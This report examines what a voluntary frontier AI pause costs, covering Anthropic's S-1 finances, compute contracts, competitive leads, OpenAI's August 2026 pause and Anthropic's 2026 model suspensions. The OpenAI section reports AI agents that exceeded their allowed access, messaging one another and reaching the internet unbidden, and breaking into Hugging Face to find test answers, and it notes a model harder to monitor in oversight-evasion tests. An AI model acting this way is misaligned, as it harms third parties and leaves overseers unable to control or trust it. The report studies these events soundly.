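# Keeping staff, revenue and investors during a voluntary frontier AI pause

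## What a voluntary pause is and who bears its costs

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A voluntary pause is a temporary halt to some or all of this work that a company chooses for safety reasons, without a legal order, while its rivals may continue. Researchers have warned about advanced AI for years, but pausing became a practical question for managers only in 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, industry leaders had come to think by then that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could afford to slow down alone. Whether a company can afford to pause depends on how it earns and spends its money.

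### The business that a pause interrupts

A frontier company works in a cycle. It raises money, orders computing power, trains a model, sells access to it, and uses it to help build the next one.

The best source on this cycle is the S-1 filed by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft, and the public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so its accounts and contract totals are good evidence. Its warnings need a more sceptical reading, because companies list every danger their lawyers can think of to protect themselves later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*,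 counted about 94 pages of such risks. A warning in the S-1 shows that the company thinks a harm is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is.

In late May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reported this valuation in the same week that Anthropic proposed an option to slow AI development worldwide. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) found that the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments.

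Much of this money will go to computing power, which Anthropic reserves well ahead of demand through compute commitments. These are long-term contracts to buy or lease computing power from data center owners such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and much of the amount is payable whether or not Anthropic uses the computing power. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) put Anthropic's cloud computing commitments at $475 billion or more, and the total including chip leases at as much as $750 billion.

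Most of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went into models it could not yet sell. By Kahn's figures, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on running the models customers were using. Revenue over the same six months was $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from businesses on consumption-based contracts, which charge customers for what they use and usually let them cut back at will.

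The finished model then helps to build its successor. Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research, and Axios reported in the summer that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) takes this to be the core of the business plan. On this reading, Anthropic wants to reach the point where AI improves AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A halt in training therefore delays both the next product and the tool that would have helped to build the one after it.

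### What counts as a pause

A voluntary pause differs from a forced shutdown, though the two can look much alike from outside. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, and both were still offline when *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the episode, appeared later that month. According to the essay, the order withdrew models already released, whereas a pause applies to building the next model and takes effect before release. A company that pauses by choice can resume when the costs mount, and everyone who bears those costs knows it, so the company will face pressure to resume that a company under orders can deflect.

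In an industry-wide slowdown, rivals also stop, under an agreement or a law. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes on this subject in his own name, distinguishes "individual" restraint, which one developer can exercise alone, from "collective" restraint, which depends on several developers. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for collective restraint in the 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier". Collective restraint spares each company most of the competitive loss, but each would still have to pay for computing power.

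An ordinary product delay has a technical or commercial cause, such as a model that performs badly or chips that arrive late. A voluntary pause differs only in its reason, and outsiders usually have no evidence of that reason beyond the company's announcement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported one such announcement on November 30. A sensible test for a pause is whether the company would have kept to its schedule without a safety concern.

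The scope of a pause is the set of activities it stops, which could include training, internal use, the release of new models and the sale of existing ones. These differ a good deal in how much it costs to stop them, and in which dangers stopping them removes.

Stopping training keeps the company's capability at its current level. Research chips sit idle or move to other work and the next model is delayed, but existing products keep earning revenue. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI halted some training for two weeks while continuing work on customer-facing products (Fortune, 2026). Stopping internal use takes the newest model away from the company's own staff and automated agents, which badly slows engineering where the model writes most of the code. It also addresses a danger that the other measures miss. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that a misbehaving model inside the company could undermine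 safety research or plant weaknesses in later models.

A company can also keep training and withhold the result. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, the first model it had publicly judged too risky for general release. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) put the company's value at around $380 billion at the time. About seven weeks later, investors bought in at a valuation two and a half times as high. Withholding one model evidently did not deter them, but this is poor evidence of how they would react to a halt in training, because they could see that the work behind Mythos was continuing. Ending existing sales is the harshest option. It cuts revenue on the day it begins, and even the government order in June applied it to only two models.

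### The five groups that can end it

A company can stop a training run without its customers' permission, but the pause lasts only as long as five groups tolerate it, because each can take away something the company needs.

- Customers can withdraw their spending, in many cases within days, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes under contracts that require little or no notice.
- Suppliers of computing power can refuse new capacity or easier terms, which hurts over months and years, while payments under the old contracts go on falling due.
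- Investors can decline the next funding round, a threat that takes months to bite if the company has cash, or sell within minutes once its shares trade publicly.
- Staff can resign and take their knowledge to a rival within weeks.
- Directors can withdraw their support from the chief executive at a single board meeting.

A company that pauses can lose revenue and investment much faster than it can end its obligations. Tully counted seven infrastructure agreements worth $630 billion in Anthropic's S-1, and 70% of that value is non-cancellable. Suppliers with non-cancellable contracts bear little of the cost of a pause, provided the company stays solvent. Customers face some inconvenience but can switch to other providers. The loss falls mainly on investors, and on employees to the extent that they hold shares.

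Staff can also pressure companies to pause. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the companies were racing too fast, and he might have stayed if there had been a pause.

Besides these five parties, everyone whom a dangerous model might harm has a stake in the decision. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, including those a dangerous model might harm. This gives the board legal discretion to accept losses for the sake of safety but does not oblige it to do so.

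### Why a lead sets the clock

A company's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the company's present capability. Suppose a company with a six-month lead stops training while its nearest rival continues at the same pace. After six months the lead is gone, and from then on the rival has the strongest model. What the first company has learned about safety by then protects users of its own models, but it helps make the rival's more capable models safer only if the rival adopts it.

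Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and points out that a developer can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. Pausing for longer means, in his terms, dropping out of the race. He does not rule that out. A company might refuse to cause a catastrophe even if another will cause it anyway, or hope to ease the pressure on others, and it could still publish safety research after falling behind. The time limit therefore applies only to a pause meant to keep the developer in front while it makes the frontier safer.

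Pausing only releases need not reduce a company's lead, since it can keep improving its models in private. The lead that matters most to the public is the one over the nearest careless rival, because if a competitor with equally good safeguards catches up, the company loses business but the public loses rather little.

Leads at the frontier are short, as far as anyone outside can tell. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, predicts that Anthropic will end up with less than a month of lead to use on a pause, though this is one writer's forecast and the true figure may be larger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that very low risk requires many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. He still wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show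 China that the United States is serious about a deal.

### The dispute over pausing alone

Most company leaders believe that a lone pause hands the frontier to less careful rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a slower pace across the industry but warned that declining to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's S-1 that the company will not do most of its proposed pacing unless others join. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), who have no company to defend, take a similar view of the incentives in *Who Can Say No?* They think that a lone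 pauser could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

Carlsmith illustrates the logic with invented numbers for two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your side builds it first and 60% if the other side does. If the other side is certain to race, racing is both safer and more profitable for yours. But if the risk falls to 10% when both hold back, a country that races anyway raises its own risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, so it may well prefer to wait as long as the other waits. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma to which Axios compared the industry, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does.

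For companies, the case against pausing alone depends heavily on the gap between 50 and 60, because a company that is no safer than its rivals cannot claim to protect anyone by staying ahead of them.

Critics attack this point because any company can believe it is the careful one, and all of them earn money by acting on that belief. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, a veteran AI safety researcher who posts as So8res (2026), calls "we can race more safely" an excuse. He asks whether being paid billions changes the morality of it, but has no confident answer. He argues that people who take on such a responsibility must do all they can to change the circumstances, and that Anthropic's leaders do not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that when Amodei called for a slower race, his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Critics can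 also point out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause if its models outran its safeguards.

A motive to exaggerate a cost does not prove that anyone has exaggerated it, and Anthropic has sometimes accepted losses for a principle. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The size of the cost is a better check on both sides. Anthropic's $122 billion in cash and short-term investments is about ten times what it spent on computing in the first half of 2026, so leaving research chips idle for a few weeks would not endanger it, and a claim that such a halt was unaffordable would be hard to believe. A pause of several years could endanger it, because it owes about $441 billion under contracts that it cannot cancel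 and its customers are free to leave.

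## Deciding what to stop: OpenAI's pause of August 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work for a few weeks in the summer of 2026. The New York Times podcast episode *OpenAI’s Two-Week Pause* (2026) presented this as the first known case of a major AI company slowing down by choice. The two weeks in the title describe only one part of the pause, because OpenAI stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time and continued others throughout. On September 3 it released Astra, the model that had caused much of the alarm.

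### The breach in July

The trouble began in May and June, during several reinforcement learning (RL) runs on research models that OpenAI never meant to release. RL is a late stage of training in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. AI agents, copies of a model working through tasks on their own, found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither in many of these runs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how much it mattered.

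OpenAI then tested the models' hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than its products have. Agents that could not solve their test problems looked for the answers elsewhere, and from July 10 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

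A model used only for internal research did most of the damage, during a test, so halting product releases would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI therefore first restricted what its models could do inside the company. It locked away the research model and stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then reviewed the blocked jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI had warned on July 21 that the new controls would come "at the cost of research velocity".

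OpenAI reported a second cause for alarm two weeks later, on August 7. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which had played no part in the breach, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level of dangerous capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy that ties safeguards to such levels. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

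### What stopped and what went on

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, is the fullest account of the pause. For two weeks, the company had stopped RL training on its latest models intended for release while engineers strengthened its research systems and tried to break into them. OpenAI gave no start or end date. The post described the two weeks as already over, and a later post placed them after the Hugging Face incident, so the pause fell sometime between late July and August 18.

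The public therefore learned of this part of the pause only after it had ended. Customers and investors could not react while it lasted, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would respond to an open-ended halt announced in advance.

OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold after the two weeks, with no end date. A "significant number" of Astra workloads (separate training and testing jobs) also stayed paused until engineers had moved them to systems that met the new security standard. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, which aims to make models behave as intended.

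OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the pause, partly to gather evidence about how the larger run might turn out. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said that other research and work on customer-facing products also continued. None of OpenAI's posts mentions withdrawing a product from sale. Sam Altman, its chief executive, still expected to ship new models soon and said that the pause would affect later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

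OpenAI paused alone. On August 14, Anthropic had published a 186-page report on its safety measures, arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed those measures. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted the role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

### What it cost

OpenAI wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. Outside estimates cover only the cost of investigating the breach. At a security conference on August 5, OpenAI staff said the investigation had used 3 million hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites three infrastructure experts who valued this computing at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips. Forlini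 considered $7 million a safe estimate, but noted that OpenAI may have taken the chips from its existing research budget, in which case it paid nothing extra.

These sums are tiny compared with the company's ordinary spending. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. At that rate, $15 million pays for less than three hours of computing.

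Idle chips probably cost OpenAI far more than the investigation. All of OpenAI's computing costs about $1.9 billion over two weeks, but the chips left idle by the two-week halt cost less than that because products and smaller runs kept much of the capacity busy. If just a twentieth of the capacity had sat idle, the waste would have been about $96 million. OpenAI has not disclosed how much sat idle, and it could have moved the chips to other work.

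The new monitoring is a lasting expense. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference (running a trained model) being monitored. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, stressed that this is not 20% of all the company's internal inference, but still called it a substantial tax. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, and The Next Web found that the company had not said how much of its computing it now monitors. If it monitored a tenth of the total, the monitoring would cost about $1 billion a year.

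In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had also moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. He said safety, security and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck to development. A company in that position would have faced some of the delay sooner or later anyway, so it is hard to say how much of it the pause caused.

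### How the largest run resumed

OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. Two days earlier, it was still holding the run back to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI announced the restart on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said the reason was that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not list the tests the run had to pass or mention approval by any outside body. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

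The length of the hold is also uncertain. The run was on hold on August 18, so the hold lasted at least ten days. If it began as soon as OpenAI disclosed the breach, it lasted a little over five weeks.

The same post did include test results for Astra. OpenAI had built a trap from the hardest problems in the hacking test that led to the breach to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of trials when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In another test, which tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. These are large improvements, but the restarted run was for future versions of Astra. The present version's good behaviour is encouraging evidence about those versions, but it doesn't guarantee that they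 will behave as well.

By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. A limited group of organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small set of testers. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. The weeks of extra work gave OpenAI better-isolated research systems and a model that kept within its limits far more often in tests, but left it with a new weakness in the monitoring it meant to rely on.

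Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the pause delayed Astra, because the company had not published a release date. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had updated its leading models that week and loosened safeguards that customers found too strict, while OpenAI was warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

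### Revenue, staff and investors afterwards

Sales did not visibly suffer. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter (July to September) and attributes the rise to demand for recent models and business products. Losses also grew, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, but nobody has separated out how much the pause contributed to them. The quarter includes the whole two-week halt and also nearly four weeks of Astra on the market. The revenue figures are good evidence that a company can stop some training for a few weeks without losing its customers, who were using existing models, but they can't show what happens when a halt lasts long enough for those models to fall behind.

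Revenue growth stalled in the autumn. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months before. Quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. The pause may have had a late effect, since the work OpenAI held back was for later models. But competition could explain the stall just as well, because Anthropic had already passed OpenAI in run-rate revenue by August, with more than $65 billion against roughly $40 billion. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's run-rate at nearly $70 billion in late September, but this figure is best left aside because it is far above what EconoTimes gives for the same time.

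OpenAI lost many senior people that summer. When Axios covered the pause, it listed the heads of ethics and of safety systems among the recent departures, and ThePrint added the chief operating officer, the chief revenue officer and the head of data centers. None of the reports attributes any of these exits to the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without the pause. That is plausible, but no one has published a count of resignations before and after the pause that could test it.

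Almost nothing is known about how investors reacted. OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in March and filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, both before the breach. Its shares did not trade publicly, and no new funding round during the pause showed how it affected the company's valuation. Heath found it hard not to imagine a strong market reaction if OpenAI had been listed. Forlini expected the handling of the breach to influence the price at which OpenAI eventually sells shares. If it does, that price may reflect what investors think, but they will be judging the breach and the pause together.

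### How voluntary it was

The pause was voluntary in that no government ordered it. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) nonetheless already required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios and Forlini both treated the Astra slowdown as a requirement of this policy. However, OpenAI's leaders had the final say, overseen by a board committee, and they were already rewriting the framework in August.

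OpenAI also stopped less than a plain reading of its own rule would suggest, since work on Astra that met the new controls continued throughout the pause. OpenAI could answer that it had specified those controls on the day it announced its finding, which would satisfy the rule's wording almost at once, but a rule that the company can satisfy so quickly does not force a long pause.

The framework does less to explain the two-week halt in training, which OpenAI linked to the Hugging Face breach. If the halt began in late July, it was over or nearly over before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, so no rule for Critical models could have required it.

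OpenAI also faced growing outside pressure. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to the company in August to demand more details of the breach, and CyberScoop reported that Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena. Breaking into another company's systems is a serious crime when a person does it, but the law is unsettled on who is responsible when an AI agent does it. A company facing this scrutiny and legal uncertainty has strong reasons to repair its systems before it trains a larger model.

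Still, OpenAI had a choice. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, in their case after staff mistakenly gave them internet access, and Anthropic decided it did not need to stop. OpenAI's pause is best described as a choice made under pressure, after an accident, and partly in line with a promise that it could have read more loosely or more strictly.

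### The charge that it was marketing

Some people took the announcement for advertising. A reader's comment on MacRumors (2026) called the delay "hype pumping" ahead of OpenAI's stock market debut, and 32 other readers approved. Anonymous comments aren't evidence of what OpenAI intended, but the suspicion has some basis, because calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it is powerful. Axios (2026) reported that Altman wanted people to see OpenAI as "the most responsible company", and he was preparing to sell shares. Business Analytics Review's *OpenAI Paused a Model. What It Actually Built Was a Moat* went further and argued that strict safety reviews become a barrier to smaller competitors.

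OpenAI said it paused because its researchers had seen worrying behaviour in unreleased models. In an interview summarized in Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*, Altman said the decision came from a collection of observations that showed "various degrees of misalignment". He told Sources, in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum.

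Several facts favour this account over the cynical one. OpenAI published a great deal that made it look careless, including that it had missed warnings for weeks (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In his Stratechery interview, Brockman had to explain why the company had not used its own models to examine its defences sooner. The danger was also real, since Hugging Face had suffered a break-in. In its tests of Astra, OpenAI also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, which the model turned into working attacks.

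A company can have both commercial and sincere motives for pausing. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, wrote that "safety is the product", because a company whose models run out of control will not keep its customers for long. On this view, OpenAI paused to fix a defect, as a carmaker might stop a production line, and didn't have to choose between its conscience and its business. The comparison works better for dangers that customers would notice than for dangers that fall mostly on strangers, which a company could leave unfixed without losing customers.

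Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined how OpenAI's models had behaved in the breach, but the public has only the company's word for what it stopped and for how long. OpenAI could have answered much of the suspicion by publishing the dates of the halt, the share of chips it affected and the conditions for restarting, and by having an outside group confirm them. Another company that plans a pause should expect the same suspicion and could prepare that evidence beforehand.

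### Choosing how much to stop

OpenAI's decisions in July and August covered several points on a scale from blocking a single experiment to closing the business. The table lists the options from narrowest to widest. "Safety time" means time to study a danger or build protections before the danger grows, and "hurt first" means the group that would probably feel the loss soonest, whether customers, suppliers, investors, staff or directors. Apart from the examples, the entries are judgments based on how these companies earn and spend money, because no company has voluntarily tried the wider options.

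| What stops | Nearest example in 2026 | Hurt first | Safety time it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only work that fails a security standard | OpenAI's Astra workloads from August 7 | Staff, whose experiments wait | Days or weeks to repair research systems, while the model may keep improving elsewhere |
| Release of one new model | Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April; OpenAI's delay of Astra | Customers, who wait or try a rival's model | Weeks or months to build protections against misuse, but none against accidents inside the company |
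| One large training run | OpenAI's largest RL run, until August 28 | Staff on that project | A delay to the next jump in capability, with smaller runs supplying evidence in the meantime |
| All RL training of models meant for release | OpenAI's two-week halt | Investors, because the next products arrive later | A delay to everything on its way to customers, though research-only models may still advance |
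| All frontier training | None | Investors, who pay for idle chips while rivals catch up | Up to the length of the company's lead, if it means to stay in front |
| All frontier training and internal use of the newest model | None in full; OpenAI briefly stopped models that could run code in its research clusters | Staff, who lose a tool that writes much of their code | The same, plus protection from a model that misbehaves inside the company, though safety research slows too |
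| All of the above and existing sales | None by choice; the US government's order in June covered two Anthropic models | Customers, who lose a service the same day | Protection from released models as well, for as long as the cash lasts |

Suppliers never come first, because their contracts are fixed. Directors never do either, because they mostly come under pressure after one of the other groups complains.

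A wider pause is not always safer. In July the danger came from tests of a research model with a route to the internet, and the narrow measure in the first row dealt with it directly. Delaying a product would have cost OpenAI more and left that route open. But if a company fears what its next model might become, tighter security around its present work does not slow that model's development. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, was addressing this larger danger when he told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*) that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". He called on governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems altogether.

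The company must also decide how the pause will end. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a company should give itself "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of fixing a delay in advance. That makes sense for safety, since nobody knows beforehand how long a repair will take, but investors and staff find it much harder to plan around a halt without an end date. OpenAI in effect combined the two approaches. Its broad halt in training lasted two weeks, which limited the expense, and only the run that worried it most was left without a date. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally. An open-ended hold is therefore most vulnerable when the company has not written down what evidence would end it, since those who want to resume can argue that the evidence is already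 good enough.

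## Keeping customers and revenue

OpenAI's two-week halt in training ended before customers had much reason to look elsewhere. A company that stops for longer can keep selling its existing models, but those models won't improve while rivals' products do. How much revenue it loses depends on how soon customers see a better offer and how easily they can switch.

### How customers leave

When a company stops training, its existing model still works as well as before, at the same price. The company starts losing business when a rival releases something better or cheaper. Customers can then send new projects to the rival immediately and move older ones the next time they review their costs.

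Most heavy users can do this without finding a new supplier. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, from the payments company Ramp, covers US businesses on Ramp's platform that buy AI through model-serving platforms, which offer many developers' models in one place. In June 2026 the median firm in this group spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median AI-spending business. Of these firms, 93.2% also used Anthropic, 85.8% used OpenAI and 96.4% used at least one, which means about 83% used both.

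Anthropic's contracts do little to keep such customers. Of the $16.28 billion it earned in the first half of 2026, about $13.1 billion came from businesses on consumption-based contracts. Kahn found that remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue the company has not yet recognized, were only about $10.8 billion at the end of June. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), that figure combines advance payments with amounts due under non-cancelable contracts.

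Anthropic then had $16.96 billion in revenue in the third quarter alone, according to the amended S-1 cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that pace, the $10.8 billion under contract is less than two months of revenue, and some of it may not arrive for years because the contracts can run that long. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

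Anthropic's revenue also depends heavily on a few large customers. Sacra, a research firm, reports that about 11,900 customers provided 74% of revenue over the year to September, and that the five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. During a pause, customers would probably stop increasing their spending before they cut it.

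A paused company loses revenue if its sales fall below their current level, and it forgoes growth if it misses the extra revenue that releasing better models would have brought in. It can forgo billions in growth while its sales are still rising. Lost revenue threatens its ability to pay current bills, while forgone growth threatens plans that assume larger sales later, including the payments for computing power that Anthropic has already promised.

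No frontier company has paused long enough for anyone to measure either loss directly, but three episodes at Anthropic in 2026 are similar enough to a pause to be useful evidence.

### Nineteen days without the best models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had the same underlying abilities but fewer restrictions, and only selected organizations could use it. Three days later, after Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch both models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Customers could still use its less powerful models,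 including Claude Opus 4.8.

The government restored access in stages, first letting more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026).

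Ramp detected no clear loss of customers. The share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points to 39.5%. However, a business that spends ten dollars counts the same as one that spends ten million, so usage could have fallen sharply without affecting these shares.

The suspension slowed Anthropic's growth but took away little or none of the revenue it already had. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reported that growth took a hit in June, largely because of the suspension, and then rebounded. Run-rate revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Anthropic has not published a figure for June, but its other figures give a lower bound. Second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, and a run-rate of $47 billion means about $3.9 billion in May.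 If April was no better than May, which is a safe guess for a company growing this fast, June revenue was at least $3.7 billion. That is at worst about 5% below May's, and June may have been higher than May.

Fable itself never regained the excitement of its launch. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in July it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent on its models. (Tokens are the pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill usage.) Ramp put this down to price, since Fable cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time. The suspension may also have contributed. Anthropic had agreed to new safeguards that passed some requests to Opus 4.8, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding. Hammond also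 mentions that the government's data retention rules put some businesses off. Anthropic's rebound in July must have come mostly from its other models.

This episode was harder on customers than a voluntary pause in training would be in one way, because the order took away a product without warning. It was easier on them in other ways. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone had come to depend on it. Anthropic told customers that it was working to restore access as soon as possible, and customers could blame the government. Most importantly, Anthropic went on developing new models and released Claude Opus 5 on July 24. The suspension is good evidence that customers will put up with a company's second-best model for a few weeks. They might be less patient if a competitor had overtaken the company's best model and the company had no plans to replace it.

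### Withholding Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic chose to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in government and technology, so that organizations running critical infrastructure could find and repair weaknesses in their systems. Other customers waited about two months for a model of the same class, until Fable arrived in June.

Anthropic's revenue meanwhile rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.56 billion in the second. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, with 34.4% of the businesses on Ramp to OpenAI's 32.3%. Ramp used an older method for these figures, so they should not be compared with those for June.

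Anthropic still gave up some revenue by waiting, and Fable's later sales give a rough idea of how much. If a public version of Mythos had taken the same 11.4% of spending in April and May, without drawing any of it from other Claude models, it would have added at most about $1 billion over the two months. The true figure is probably well below that, because many buyers would have switched from another Claude model.

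Withholding Mythos did little harm to Anthropic's business because Anthropic had a better model than its rivals and could release a version of it as soon as the safeguards were ready. Customers who knew this had a reason to stay. A company that stops training has no such model to promise and cannot respond to a rival's next release with a new model of its own.

### The slow third quarter

The best available guide to a longer pause is a sharp slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth that happened without a pause. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Almost any other company would still consider that a very good quarter.

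Mowshowitz attributes it mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with competitors' in usefulness. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions Fable's data retention rules and a possible summer dip in business usage. Hammond's reporting supports the first explanation. By late August, OpenAI's run-rate revenue had risen 35% in the quarter, and people with knowledge of the matter credited the July launch of GPT-5.6.

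The timing also fits, because growth slowed after Fable had come back, when customers had a strong and cheaper alternative from OpenAI. Between May and July, during and just after the suspension, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 18% a month. July's run-rate implies revenue of about $5.4 billion for that month, which leaves $11.5 billion of the quarter's revenue for August and September, or about $5.8 billion a month. If Anthropic calculated the run-rate and the quarterly figures in the same way, growth had dropped to around 4% a month.

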